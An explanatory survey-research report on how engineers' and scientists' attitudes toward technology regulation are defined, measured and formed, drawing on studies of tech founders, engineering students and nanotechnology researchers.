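# How Engineers' Attitudes Toward Regulation Form and Shift in Biotechnology, Aviation, Cryptocurrency and AI

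## What an attitude toward regulation is and how it is measured

Technologists, meaning the engineers, scientists and developers who design, build or research a technology, often help shape the rules that govern it. They advise legislators, sit on the committees that write technical standards, and in some industries check their own employer's products on a regulator's behalf. Regulators usually know less about a new technology than its makers do, so they depend on them for facts and sometimes for judgement. They also depend on technologists to follow the rules once they exist, such as those for testing software or storing a virus. Technologists' views of such rules vary a good deal between biotechnology, aviation, cryptocurrency and artificial intelligence (AI). Comparing these fields requires clarity about what an attitude toward regulation is and how an outsider could identify one.

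### What counts as regulation

Scholars have long disagreed about what counts as regulation. Koop and Lodge (2015), in *What is regulation?*, examined how the most-cited articles in six social science disciplines use the term. Few of the articles define it, but most share a view of the standard case, in which a public body deliberately sets binding standards for the economic activity of private parties, monitors compliance and punishes breaches. The disagreements are about borderline cases. The sociologist Philip Selznick confined regulation to activities that a community values, which excludes most outright prohibitions. Other scholars class disclosure duties with taxes and subsidies, as indirect ways of steering behaviour. The legal scholar Julia Black's definition covers any sustained attempt to change other people's behaviour according to set standards, and does not mention a state.

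For comparing technologists, it is most useful to define regulation as any binding rule that a state sets or backs, including bans and disclosure duties. Self-regulation means rules that a profession, research field or company sets and enforces on itself. The distinction matters because a technologist may favour self-regulation in order to keep the state out. "Safety rules" is a looser term for rules of either kind that aim to prevent harm.

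| Kind of rule | What it does | Plain example |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Requires official permission before someone acts | A driver must pass a test before driving alone |
| Technical standard | Sets a measure that a product or process must meet | A child's car seat must hold in a crash at a given speed |
| Disclosure duty | Requires someone to publish or report information | A food company must list allergens on the packet |
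| Liability | Makes whoever causes harm pay for it afterwards | The maker of a faulty ladder compensates the person who fell |
| Ban | Forbids an activity or product | Builders may not use asbestos |
| Self-regulation | Leaves a trade or profession to police itself | Film studios run their own age-rating board |
| Delegated certification | Lets a manufacturer's employees make approval findings for the regulator | An aircraft company's engineer certifies, on the regulator's behalf, that a seat meets the fire standard |

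Delegated certification is a way of checking compliance, so it can accompany a licence or a standard. An engineer can approve of the standard and still object to who checks compliance with it.

### Which rule, on whom, enforced by whom

An attitude toward regulation is an evaluation of at least three things: the rule, the people it binds and the body that enforces it. In *Attitude-Behavior Relations*, the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein (1977) reviewed research on whether attitudes predict behavior and found a strong link only where both concerned the same target and action. An engineer's opinion of regulation in general is therefore weak evidence of whether they will back a particular licensing bill.

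Americans polled in 2012 were more favorable to specific kinds of regulation than to regulation in general. *What Does It Mean that the Public Overwhelmingly Supports Specific Types of Regulation* (Shapiro, 2012) reports that 52% of the public told the Pew Research Center that government regulation of business usually does more harm than good, while 40% called it necessary to protect the public interest. Yet between 70% and 89% wanted to keep or expand each of five specific kinds, including car safety and prescription drugs. On food production and packaging, 53% wanted stronger rules and 36% wanted them left as they were (Pew Research Center, *Views of Government Regulation*, 2012). General opinion has since become more favorable, with about six in ten Americans saying in a later Pew survey that regulation protects the public interest (Zeale, *No strong majority favors government deregulation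 of business*).

Engineers may also give the same answer to a survey question while disagreeing outright. Suppose three engineers at a company that makes delivery drones all answer yes to the question "Should drones be regulated?"

- The flight-test engineer wants the national aviation agency to license every model before it flies, even if approval takes two years.
- The software engineer wants a national law mainly to override dozens of conflicting city ordinances. Under it, manufacturers would certify their own drones against a standard that the industry writes.
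- The battery engineer wants a ban on drones over housing, whoever built or approved them.

The survey shows unanimous support, but the software engineer would lobby against the licensing bill, and the battery engineer would see both of the other proposals as permitting flights that should stop.

Asking people to choose between specific proposals can separate those who give the same answer to a general question. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 members of the public in seven countries, and first asked how far they agreed that AI "requires regulation". Respondents then chose between pairs of invented proposals, which varied in their aim (innovation or safety), in who governs (public authority or technology firms) and in level (national or international). The aim mattered most, with safety-first proposals 12 percentage points more likely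 to be chosen, roughly four times the gap on either of the other dimensions. Brazilians broadly agreed that AI needs regulation, but their choices also showed a slight preference for letting technology firms regulate themselves, which could not be seen from their answers to the first question.

### Worry, trust, ideology and compliance

People who fear a technology tend to want rules for it, but fear and support for rules are separate things. Using a statistical model of survey answers, *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) estimates that about 86% of people who think the European Union's AI rules are not strict enough agree with an item labelled "AIUncontrollable", as do about 59% of people who find the rules too strict. Someone can think a technology is dangerous and also think that the proposed rule would not reduce the danger, or that the agency in charge is not capable of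 doing its job.

Trust in government is an even poorer proxy for attitudes toward regulation. In *Regulation and Distrust*, Aghion, Algan and colleagues (2010) found that, across 57 countries, those where people distrust one another require more legal steps to open a business. Distrust accounted for about a third of the variation. Distrustful people wanted more state control even where they believed officials were corrupt, because, the economists argue, they feared unchecked entrepreneurs more. The pattern did not hold among poor countries alone. Lundgren and Tallberg found that neither trust in government nor left-right ideology predicted support for AI regulation, but seeing AI as a high risk did. These findings are about the general public, and ideology could still matter a great deal in an occupation that attracts people of one political outlook.

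Willingness to comply with a rule is also different from support for it. In *Talk Is Cheap*, the sociologists Jerolmack and Khan (2014) describe a 1950s study of a small Kansas community whose residents publicly condemned alcohol and voted to keep the town dry, though many of them drank moderately at home. In engineering, it is probably more familiar to see people comply with a rule they don't support, such as by filling in every line of a safety form they think is useless.

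### Saying and doing

Stated support is approval that a person expresses in a survey or an interview. Revealed support is approval shown by an act that may involve risk or sacrifice, such as signing a letter by name, resigning or donating money. Jerolmack and Khan use the term "attitudinal fallacy" for inferring how people will act from what they tell a researcher. They cite a study of employers by Devah Pager and Lincoln Quillian. Employers' survey answers about a hypothetical applicant implied a 61.7% chance that they would call back a Black ex-offender. When such men actually applied, the callback rate was 14.7%.

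Lamont and Swidler (2014), in *Methodological Pluralism and the Possibilities and Limits of Interviewing*, replied to that argument that the match between attitudes and behaviour is too narrow a test of what interviews are for. Tavory (2020), summarising the exchange in *Interviews and Inference*, noted that defenders of interviewing treat talk as a kind of action in its own right. Jerolmack and Khan accept that polls predict votes well. This is probably because the poll question closely resembles the act of voting, which is Ajzen and Fishbein's point. By the same reasoning, "Do you favour responsible oversight?" should predict behaviour less well than "Would you vote for this bill next month?", because it doesn't describe a particular act.

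### Surveys

Of the usual methods, only a survey can estimate how common a view is across a whole occupation. A survey can also show which other traits correlate with that view. Both results depend on how the questions are worded and who replies.

Small changes in the wording of a survey question can change many people's answers. In a classic experiment by the pollster Donald Rugg, which CBS News recounts, 75% of Americans would "not allow" public speeches against democracy, but only 54% would "forbid" them. *Not forbidding isn't allowing*, which covers four experiments with 1,008 German adults, attributes the gap to indifferent people, who answer no to both versions. If that explanation is right, and ignoring anyone who gave no answer, 54% of Americans wanted the speeches forbidden, 25% wanted them allowed and 21% did not much mind. A survey about releasing a new technology could likewise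 find a large or a narrow majority for restriction, depending on whether it asked about "allowing" or "forbidding" the release.

The answer options can also bias a result. In an appendix on surveying scientists, the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) criticises questionnaires that asked whether science faced a "crisis" of reproducibility. Respondents could choose a significant crisis, a slight crisis or none, so two of the three options presupposed a crisis.

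Choosing whom to survey is difficult because no complete list of scientists exists, even for one country. The National Academies recommend drawing a random sample from people who have published articles in a field. That works acceptably for university researchers, but it misses engineers who never publish, and they do much of the work of building aircraft and software.

Most people invited to take a survey will not answer. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Invitation appeals and STEM academic scientists research participation*, ran experiments inside six surveys of American academics, with response rates from 8.8% to 38%. The higher rates overstate participation because they came from a standing panel that only 7.7% of the invited scientists had joined. A 38% response within that panel represents around 3% of the people first approached. Describing the topic in the invitation also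 affected the response, but not in a consistent direction. In a survey about surveys, 44% replied to an email that did not describe the topic and 24% to one that described it at length. In a survey about COVID-19, adding a short description seems to have raised the response slightly.

A low response rate does harm when the decision to reply depends on the opinion in question. Take an invented field of 10,000 engineers, of whom 4,000 support a licensing law and 6,000 oppose it. A survey goes to all of them and 5% reply, which makes 500 answers. Suppose that supporters, who care more about the subject, reply at twice the rate of opponents. If the opponents' rate is *r*, then

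4,000 × 2*r* + 6,000 × *r* = 500,

so *r* is about 3.6% and the supporters' rate about 7.1%. The survey collects roughly 286 replies from supporters and 214 from opponents, and the headline is that 57% of engineers support the law. The true figure is 40%. The usual margin of error for 500 answers is about four points either way, so it gives no warning, and a larger survey with the same imbalance would produce the same wrong answer more precisely.

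The error here arises because supporters replied at twice the opponents' rate, and the same imbalance would distort the estimate just as much at a 50% overall response rate. A high response rate limits how large the imbalance can be. In this field, supporters could not reply at twice the opponents' rate if the overall response rate exceeded 70%, because at 70% every supporter would already have replied.

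Evidence on how often this happens is mixed. *Against All Odds* cites two older reviews in which response rates were a poor guide to bias, and a 2018 review of 69 papers that linked lower response rates to more bias. Surveys about AI raise a specific concern. In *Hybrid Panels* (2026), people who said they would probably join a survey panel combining humans and AI had a more favourable attitude toward AI than people who said they probably would not, averaging 3.63 against 3.13. These were stated intentions, but they suggest the same link between opinion and participation that produces the 57% above.

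Researchers can follow up with people who did not reply, but in an older survey of AI experts, described in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), they pressed 28 of these people and got only three answers. Researchers can also warn readers which way the bias may run. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) notes that experts already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond.

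### Ethnography

An ethnographer spends months or years watching the people under study work and talking with them. The ethnographer can see whether engineers treat a safety review as a real check or as paperwork, and who gives way when a deadline and a test result conflict. Jerolmack and Khan favour the method because the observer sees what people do as well as hearing what they say about it. They concede that findings from one site may not hold elsewhere.

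Technology companies are also hard for researchers to access. *Strategies for Obtaining Access to Secretive or Guarded Organizations* (Monahan and Fisher, 2015) describes public relations staff who field outside requests, and prospective subjects who read a researcher's publications to see whether the politics suit them. In *doing qualitative research as if counsel is hiding in the closet*, published in Contexts, a researcher who studies political elites reports that organisations' lawyers also monitor access. Researchers increasingly offer services such as writing reports or analysing data in return for access, and Monahan and Fisher warn that these bargains can lead to co-optation and self-censorship. The firms that grant access may also be the ones most comfortable with scrutiny, in which case published studies would overstate how favourably engineers as a whole view oversight.

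Some researchers bypass the employer and meet employees outside work. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson could not observe nuclear weapons scientists in their laboratories, so he got to know them in churches, hiking groups and bars, and read their specialist journals. Researchers can also meet people at industry conferences. People talk more freely, or at least differently, away from the office, but the researcher then has to rely on their accounts of what happens inside it.

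### Public acts

Letters, resignations and donations leave a dated record, often with a name and a precise demand. People take these actions without being prompted by a researcher, and the actions show that someone held a view strongly enough to take a risk for it.

Signed letters are a poor measure of how many people hold an opinion. If 200 of a company's 4,000 employees sign a letter calling for a licensing law, then at least 5% of the staff support one, assuming the signers meant what they signed. But the letter doesn't show how many of the other 3,800 also support one. They may disagree, may never have seen the letter, or may be afraid of losing a job that their mortgage or visa depends on. Signers can also have mixed reasons, since someone else wrote the letter and it usually combines several demands.

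Fear can reduce participation even in a survey. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *We Surveyed Thousands of Federal Scientists* reports a 6.9% response rate among US government scientists, compared with 15–20% in earlier rounds, and lists fear of commenting among the possible reasons. Signing a petition by name exposes a person far more than answering a questionnaire, and the exposure differs between a tenured professor and an engineer whose shares in the company have yet to vest. Signature counts are therefore hard to compare between fields, or within one field over time. A petition by AI company staff may gather more names than the last one because attitudes have changed or because signing has become safer.

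## Whether engineers arrive with their views or learn them

People often explain technologists' resistance to rules by saying that engineering itself makes people hostile to regulation. The explanation has three premises:

1. Engineers are more hostile to regulation than otherwise similar people.
2. They become hostile after entering the field.
3. Their training or work causes the change.

Only the first has good evidence, and that evidence comes from founders of American technology companies, who oppose some kinds of regulation far more than others.

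Even a large gap in views between engineers and everyone else could come from selection, socialisation or both. Selection occurs when people with certain views enter or leave an occupation. Socialisation occurs when training and work change the views of people already in it. In an invented class of 100 engineering students, half support a licensing law. If 20 of the supporters switch to other subjects, only 30 of the remaining 80 students support the law, so support falls from 50% to about 38% even though nobody has changed their mind. To separate the two processes, a researcher has to follow the same people over time, or at least survey them before they start.

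### Founders compared with other Americans

*Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (2018) provides the best-known evidence. In February 2017, Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra invited 4,245 founders and chief executives listed in Crunchbase, a technology industry database, to take a political survey. They received 691 replies (16%) and kept the 603 from US citizens and residents. For comparison, they surveyed 1,152 donors to the two main parties (a response rate of about 7%) and 1,636 members of the public. About 72 members of the public (4.4%) said they were millionaires, as did most of the founders.

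The founders were mostly Democrats, and 75% had supported Hillary Clinton in 2016. They also favoured redistribution, with 82% backing universal healthcare even if it meant higher taxes and 76% wanting higher taxes on people earning over $250,000 a year. But 82% thought the government should make it easier to fire workers, and 74% wanted labour unions to lose influence, a view shared by 18% of Democratic donors. On an overall scale of support for regulation, the founders scored slightly below Republican donors.

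Each group also chose between four combinations of policy, and only among the founders did a majority pick redistribution without tight regulation of business.

| Group | Regulate tightly and redistribute | Redistribute only | Regulate tightly only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology founders | 17.9% | 60.1% | 2.8% | 19.3% |
| Democratic donors | 62.6% | 34.7% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| Republican donors | 2.8% | 20.9% | 1.6% | 74.7% |
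| Democrats in the public | 53.8% | 36.3% | 6.0% | 3.9% |
| Republicans in the public | 28.8% | 34.5% | 9.3% | 27.4% |
| Millionaires in the public | 31.8% | 30.3% | 9.1% | 28.8% |

About 79% of founders rejected tight regulation, compared with 59% of millionaires and 40% of ordinary Democrats. Differences in education, gender, age, income and region did not explain the gap. The founders do not fit the label "libertarian" either, since only 23.5% agreed that they would like a society where the government provides only defence and police, compared with 43.8% of ordinary Democrats.

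Broockman and colleagues conclude that founders' hostility to regulation comes partly from a general liking for markets and entrepreneurs, in addition to any financial interest. Ferenstein, in Brookings' *A deeper look at Silicon Valley's long-term politics*, raised the possibility that founders' liberalism is merely opportunistic. To test for self-interest, Broockman and colleagues asked half of each sample whether it was fair for the taxi company Uber to raise its prices when demand is high, and the other half whether it was fair for florists to do so on a holiday. Among founders, 93% called Uber's pricing fair and 96% the florists', while 61% of ordinary Democrats thought the florists' pricing unfair. Similar shares of founders wanted to weaken private-sector unions (76%) and public-sector unions (72%), although founders do not have to bargain with the latter.

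The researchers' scale mostly covers labour and product markets, with questions such as whether to regulate Uber like taxis, whether gig workers should have the same protections as regular employees, and how hard it should be to fire people. It does not measure attitudes to safety rules as such. A founder could oppose all of the labour and market rules and still want strict testing of a new aircraft.

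The nearest evidence comes from a question about whether regulation should increase, stay the same or decrease in several industries. The researchers scored opposition from 0 (increase) to 1 (decrease). Their published coefficients put the founders' average for drones, self-driving cars and internet data at 0.348. Since "stay the same" counts as one half, an average of *m* means that

share wanting more − share wanting less = 1 − 2*m* = 1 − 0.696 ≈ 0.30.

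Across the three technology areas combined, founders' answers in favour of more regulation outnumbered those in favour of less by about 30 percentage points, compared with about 49 points among other Democrats (donors and citizens combined). Founders were slightly more opposed to regulation in these areas than in finance, health insurance and oil and gas, where their average was 0.283. The question did not separate safety rules from other kinds of regulation.

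How unusual founders' views of regulation look depends heavily on the comparison group and the kind of rule. On a four-point scale of agreement with the general statement that government regulation of business "does more harm than good," founders averaged 2.61, about the same as ordinary Democrats (2.58) but well above Democratic donors (1.67). When the statement named the financial industry instead, agreement fell to 2.11 among founders and 2.38 among ordinary Democrats, so founders were less hostile to regulation than ordinary Democrats were.

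### Founders and the engineers they employ

This evidence describes founders and chief executives rather than engineers in general. Crunchbase lists them because they run companies, which they can do with a business degree. *Silicon Valley Liberal-tarians* (Malhotra, 2023) describes the subject of this research as elites who play a key role in the Silicon Valley business community. A typical founder in the survey had about 100 employees, whose interests on firing and unions are opposed to the founder's. If a liking for entrepreneurs explains the founders' views, it should be strongest in people who chose to become entrepreneurs, whatever they studied.

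The political scientist Niels Selling and his colleague Pontus Strimling studied the political views of American tech workers in a 2023 paper. In *Unique values among workers in tech*, an Institute for Futures Studies interview about the study, Selling says that only people in arts and entertainment are more liberal than tech workers, and that no sector's employees are more anti-establishment. Technology had the fourth-largest ideological gap between leaders and employees among 18 sectors, even though its leaders are less conservative than those elsewhere. Selling attributes the workers' values to the profession rather than the firms, but says it is unclear how they come to hold them. Possible explanations include early immersion in online culture and university education.

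Selling's left-liberal values include environmentalism and economic redistribution, which usually go with support for regulation. Anti-establishment values include distrust of established political figures, which could make someone doubt the regulator. A tech worker with both sets of values might want strict rules but have little faith in the agency that enforces them. *The Stark Political Divide Between Tech CEOs and Their Employees*, in *The New Republic*, describes a similar break with management in tech workers' campaigns against contracts with the Pentagon and other agencies. It presents the campaigns as a movement of people organising as workers and rejecting their leaders' hostility to the state, although some commentators had attributed them to Silicon Valley's libertarianism.

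Using two international surveys, Be'ery, Epstein and Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2025) found in *Let that sink in* that tech workers outside the US tend to share the cultural liberalism of their American counterparts but not their economic preferences or anti-establishment feeling. This suggests that engineering itself does not produce a particular view of government. *The high-tech elite* (2025), which draws on the European Social Survey from 2012 to 2020, reports that software developers differ in their values from other occupations, while non-developers in tech resemble managers and professionals in other industries. A survey that combines the two groups will therefore miss some of what is distinctive about developers.

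Engineers were at odds with their employers long before the software industry existed. The historian Edwin Layton described the conflict in *The Revolt of the Engineers* (1971), a history of the American profession. Early on, many engineers hoped to control their own work, as doctors did, rather than take orders from bosses with no engineering education. A column in IEEE-USA InSight, a magazine for electrical engineers, describes this hope as ambitious but ultimately unrealistic. A study of the profession from the National Academies Press traces the tension between individual autonomy and loyalty to an employer back to the founding of the engineering societies, and finds that it persists.

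The growth of large companies made it harder for engineers to be independent. Pursell, reviewing a history of American engineers between 1964 and 1974, writes that Cold War military demand concentrated them in big bureaucratic corporations, where they worried about the quality and security of their jobs. Kline (2008), in *From Progressivism to Engineering Studies*, writes that historians have since revised parts of Layton's account of how the profession formed, though his book remains prominent.

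Layton's conflict could explain engineers' apparent hostility to regulation without selection or socialisation. An engineer may privately think a rule is necessary but say nothing because the company opposes it, and to outsiders this silence looks the same as hostility. The founders in Crunchbase don't face this conflict because they are the ones whose approval employees need.

### Views before the first job

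Broockman and colleagues tried to separate selection from socialisation by surveying people who had not yet started work. In March 2018 they put the same questions to undergraduates at Stanford, which produces more technology founders than any other American university. The samples were 158 computer science majors and 150 biology majors, according to PsyPost's *Tech entrepreneurs don't fit the profile of libertarians*. Of the computer science majors, 57% chose redistribution without tight regulation, close to the founders' 60%. Of the biology majors, 39% did, close to the 36% of Democrats in the public. The 18-point difference has a margin of error of about 11 points either way, so it is probably real but could be quite small.

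The computer science students also matched the founders on whether it is acceptable for florists and Uber to raise their prices, but they resembled other Democrats on unions. We would expect this pattern if people come to like markets early and come to dislike unions from having to deal with one.

This is good evidence against the idea that work in the industry creates the whole pattern, but it does not show what effect education has. The students had already chosen computer science and taken some of its classes, and the researchers surveyed them only once. The students may also have been thinking about their future interests as founders. Broockman and colleagues reply that self-interest would not explain why the same students want to tax the wealthy, but they accept that they cannot establish cause from their evidence.

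The Freshman Survey, a much larger source, reaches new American college students before teaching begins. *The Politics of Aspiration* (Keskintürk, 2026) used 9.5 million of its responses from 1976 to 2010 and found that liberals and conservatives want different careers. In 2010, students sorted into intended careers by politics about as much as by socioeconomic background and 71% as much as by race, but only 22% as much as by gender. Most of this political sorting occurred through the choice of college and intended major. It was stronger among students from richer families, perhaps because having more money leaves them freer to consider politics when choosing a job.

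Selection by political outlook therefore occurs and begins early. Keskintürk measured whether students called themselves liberal, moderate or conservative. Researchers have also tested whether this trait predicts views on regulation among nanoscientists and AI researchers. The founders show that such a label can be a poor predictor of a person's view of a particular rule.

### What engineering school changes

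*Changing Minds* (Goldstein and Kolerman Shemer, 2025) tracked about 300,000 students at 477 colleges, using the same freshman survey and its follow-up at graduation. Among students in engineering, mathematics and computer science, the share calling themselves liberal or far left rose by 6 percentage points, and the share calling themselves conservative or far right fell by almost 3.

Most other students moved left too, so the economists compared students who started college with similar politics, intended majors and life goals but graduated in different fields. By that measure, studying engineering left people about 0.06 standard deviations further right than studying natural science would have. Business and economics had a larger effect, at 0.14. For comparison, the gap between new students from New York and from Texas is 0.32 standard deviations.

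Their data also include opinions on specific policies. The percentages below are the shares who agreed with each statement, before any adjustment for differences between the students.

| Statement | Engineering and maths, entry | Engineering and maths, graduation | Natural sciences, entry | Natural sciences, graduation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government should do more to control handgun sales | 77.6% | 74.6% | 82.2% | 81.1% |
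| Climate change should be a federal priority | 64.0% | 78.9% | 71.0% | 84.5% |
| The country needs a national health care plan | 62.3% | 60.1% | 66.0% | 69.2% |
| Wealthy people should pay more tax | 61.2% | 58.3% | 62.1% | 63.3% |
| An individual can do little to change society | 26.4% | 30.9% | 21.4% | 24.8% |

Of these issues, handgun control is the closest to a product safety rule. Future engineers arrived at college already 4.6 points less favourable to it than future natural scientists, and the gap grew to only 6.5 points by graduation. On health care and taxes, most of the gap opened during college. So engineering students seem to learn some economic conservatism there, or at least don't pick up their peers' liberalism, but most of the difference in support for gun control exists before they arrive.

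These estimates could still be wrong, partly because only about 29% of students in the relevant cohorts answered both surveys. Goldstein and Kolerman Shemer checked extensively for hidden differences between students, but their most detailed checks compare business and economics with the humanities and social sciences. An unmeasured difference could more easily produce an effect as small as engineering's. They think teaching is the main cause, because changes in classmates' politics and expected earnings made little difference. But their clearest evidence about teachers comes from the humanities and social sciences.

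Other researchers disagree about how much a field of study matters. *Education and political attitudes* (Hooghe, Marks and colleagues, 2026) cites panel surveys in which the field had an effect that self-selection could not explain. Fischer and colleagues attributed most political differences between German students in eight fields to self-selection, with economics the notable exception. According to PsyPost's summary of an analysis by Prinzing, American engineering students shift right during college, which conflicts with the leftward movement in the table's source. None of the three measured opposition to safety rules.

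The profession's code of ethics requires engineers to "hold paramount the safety, health and welfare of the public", and to notify their employer or another authority if someone overrules them and endangers the public. In *Trained to Disengage* (2010), the sociologist Erin Cech examined whether engineering students come to take this duty more seriously. Her sample was 245 students who entered engineering in 2003 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the University of Massachusetts Amherst, Olin College and Smith College, and stayed in the subject.

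Students' average rating of the importance of public engagement to a successful career fell from 4.35 out of 5 in the first year to 3.89 by the third. The steepest drop was in the importance of understanding how people use machines, from 4.28 to 3.55, while "professional and ethical responsibilities" fell only from 4.31 to 4.19. On a separate four-point scale of social consciousness, which covers things like helping others and improving society, the average fell from 2.90 to 2.72 over four years. Cech followed the same students throughout, so students leaving engineering cannot explain the decline.

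The cause is harder to establish. Students who thought their programme gave little weight to ethics and policy in the first year showed larger declines later, and Cech calls this relationship causal. But the study measured a programme's emphasis by students' own impressions, and students who care about ethics may notice that emphasis more. The statistical models also explained only around 5% of the variation in how much students changed. The study had no comparison group from other subjects, so some of the decline may be disillusionment that other students also feel. First-year averages were above 4 out of 5, which left more room to fall than to rise. In Goldstein and Kolerman Shemer's data, the belief that an individual can do little to change society grew by 4.5 points among engineering students and by 3.4 among natural scientists, which suggests that engineering is not the whole explanation.

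In *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education* (2014), Cech extended the work to 326 students and followed them until 18 months after graduation. According to a summary of the paper, concern for public welfare did not recover among those who took engineering jobs. Cech attributes this to a professional culture that treats social and political questions as irrelevant to "real" engineering. Someone who absorbs that culture could well be indifferent to regulation or glad to leave it to lawyers, but Cech did not ask about support for rules. The findings are evidence that engineers learn to disengage, which is different from becoming hostile to regulation.

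Education can apparently have the opposite effect too. Cech and Finelli (2024), in *Learning to prioritize the public good*, surveyed a representative sample of practising American engineers. Those who remembered learning about public welfare in engineering classes were more likely to understand their duty to protect the public and to have acted on a concern at work. Training by employers or professional societies had comparatively little impact, and nearly a third said they had never had any such training. The survey relied on recollection, and engineers who already cared about public welfare may remember the lessons better.

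Cech's four colleges served mostly white and wealthy students. Wilson and Bowen (2025), in *Longitudinal Impact of Engineering Education on Sociopolitical Concern*, planned to repeat the survey questions every year from autumn 2025 at five California State University campuses, whose students are poorer and mostly not white. Like Cech, they planned to survey only engineering students, so their results will not show whether students in other subjects change in the same way.

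*How Do Tech-Workers' Values and Politics Evolve*, a German study by Be'ery, Epstein and Sulitzeanu-Kenan, describes whether tech workers bring their views to the field or learn them there as an unanswered question. Under a plan registered in February 2026, the researchers will use a long-running household survey to follow people from before university into their careers. They will compare each person's later answers with their earlier ones, and tech workers with people in other elite occupations. They had announced no results when they published their abstract. The survey covers life goals and party preference, so it could show when tech workers' politics form, but not what they think of any particular rule.

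## Perceived risk and distance from the work

An engineer's politics are at best a rough guide to what the engineer thinks of a particular rule. The engineer's view of the technology may be a better one. People who think a technology is dangerous tend to want rules for it, and working closely with a technology would plausibly change how dangerous it looks. These ideas are separate, because perceived risk could drive support for rules even if closeness to the work had no consistent effect on perceived risk. Engineers would then disagree among themselves about regulation much as outsiders do, depending on how much danger they see. People often combine the two ideas, arguing that engineers want rules because they understand the dangers best, or that they don't because they have grown used to the dangers.

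Nanotechnology is a good test of both ideas, because researchers surveyed its scientists about risk and regulation while the rules were still unsettled. These scientists manipulate matter at the scale of atoms and molecules, usually below 100 nanometres, and the resulting products include scratch-resistant car paint and some sunscreens. In the 2000s, several American agencies shared responsibility for such products without a common framework or much data on the health risks.

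### A survey of leading nanoscientists

Arizona State University's *Scientists, public differ on nanotechnology regulation views* summarises the main survey, which Corley, Scheufele and Hu carried out. From 91,479 nanotechnology publications from 2005 and 2006, they selected authors who worked in the US, had finished their studies and had at least five citations. That left 1,022 people, of whom 363 returned a questionnaire in mid-2007 (a response rate of 39.5%, by a formula that allows for ineligible names). Only 6% worked in industry, while 80% had an individual government grant or contract, so the results describe prominent academic researchers rather than engineers in companies.

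Each scientist rated two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), one saying that academic nanotechnology research should be regulated and the other saying the same of commercial research. Adding the two ratings gives a support score from 2 to 10. The researchers then used regression, a method for estimating how an outcome varies with several traits at once. In simplified form, their model was:

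support = constant + *b*₁ × perceived risk + *b*₂ × perceived benefit + *b*₃ × economic conservatism + … + error

Each *b* is a coefficient. If *b*₁ were 0.5 (an invented figure), scientists who rated the risk one point higher would score half a point higher on support, on average, than scientists who matched them on every other trait in the model.

A positive coefficient does not mean that most scientists want rules, because it would be the same if every scientist's support score were a point lower. It also does not show that worry about risk causes support. Scientists who dislike rules for other reasons may talk the risks down, and something the survey did not measure, such as having seen a laboratory accident, could increase both worry and support. Beaudrie, Satterfield and colleagues (2014), in *Scientists versus Regulators*, reversed the order and used regulatory oversight as a predictor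 of perceived risk.

The table gives the direction of each relationship that Corley and her colleagues found.

| Scientist's trait or view | Support for regulating nanotechnology research |
|---|---|
| Sees higher risk overall | Higher |
| Sees higher benefit overall | No significant difference |
| Sees higher benefit in treating disease | Lower |
| Sees higher benefit in improving human abilities | Higher |
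| Economically conservative | Lower |
| Socially conservative | No significant difference |
| Puts fast progress ahead of protection from unknown risks | Lower |
| Male | Lower |
| Materials scientist | Higher than in other disciplines |

Scientists in the survey who worried more about privacy, defence, human health, terrorism, the environment or "tiny robots" were more likely to support regulation. The link was strongest for defence and health, and the only exception was worry about American job losses.

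The result for overall benefits surprised the researchers, who had expected enthusiasts to want fewer rules. Corley suggests that scientists see regulation as protection for the public, so they think about risks when they judge it. Another possible explanation is that most leading nanoscientists rate the benefits highly, in which case benefit ratings could hardly distinguish supporters of regulation from opponents. *Scientists' Understandings of Risk of Nanomaterials* cites a study by Gupta and colleagues, which found that usefulness and perceived benefit explained acceptance of nanotechnology among both experts and the public. But a scientist who accepts a nanoparticle drug as valuable can still want a regulator to check it.

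Some of the other results are weaker than they look in the table. Only about 50 of the 363 respondents were women and about 36 were materials scientists, so the findings on gender and discipline depend on small groups. The item about putting fast progress ahead of protection nearly restates opposition to regulation, so it does little to explain that opposition. Enthusiasm for improving human abilities went with more support for regulation, but the researchers could only speculate that these scientists might doubt such uses would stay under control without government.

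Gender, discipline and values together explained 15.7% of the variation in support. Overall views of risk and benefit added 6.8%, and views of specific applications another 9.4%, leaving about 68% unexplained. The researchers entered values into the model first, so any variation that values and perceived risk both explain (because economic conservatives see less danger, for example) was attributed to values. The figures therefore do not show that values matter more than perceived risk.

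### Which applications need rules

Corley and her colleagues also asked scientists whether current regulations were sufficient in eight areas. Scientists saw the greatest need for new rules in privacy, human enhancement, medicine and the environment, and the least in military uses and computers. The researchers point out that this matches the areas where scientists perceived the most risk: human health, privacy, terrorism and the environment. The match is imperfect, because worry about defence was among the strongest predictors of support for regulation, yet scientists mostly thought existing military rules were enough. They may have trusted the armed forces to control their own technology, or they may have been thinking of other countries' weapons, which American rules would not cover.

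For a 2008 study, Besley, Kramer and Priest surveyed 177 American nanotechnology researchers. *Expert Views on Regulatory Preparedness for Managing the Risks of Nanotechnologies* (Beaudrie, Satterfield and colleagues, 2013) cites the study as evidence that experts differ over the need for oversight. Respondents saw the greatest risk, the greatest need for regulation and the least adequate existing rules in the same two areas, public health and the environment. Their answers also separated health and environmental risks from "social risks" such as invasion of privacy, weapons and economic disruption. A scientist could therefore worry about nanotechnology and support a toxicity test for sunscreen without having any view on surveillance devices.

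In both surveys, higher perceived risk was associated with more support for rules, even at the level of particular applications. This is fairly good evidence that the two are linked, although each survey questioned people only once. It is not evidence about closeness to the work, since all respondents were nanotechnology researchers.

### Why scientists' values can matter and still matter less

Corley and her colleagues found that economic conservatism predicted opposition to regulation even after accounting for perceived risk and benefit. Scheufele attributed this to the lack of conclusive data, warning that policymakers who ask scientists about uncertain findings will get "both their professional judgment and their personal views". If Scheufele is right, ideology should influence scientists' views less as toxicologists learn more.

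*Attitudinal Gap* (Su, Cacciatore and colleagues, 2013) compared leading nanoscientists with a representative sample of Americans and found that the scientists relied much less on their values when forming views on regulation. Among the public, liberals and more religious people were more likely to support regulation. The scientists based their views largely on whether regulation would hold back scientific progress.

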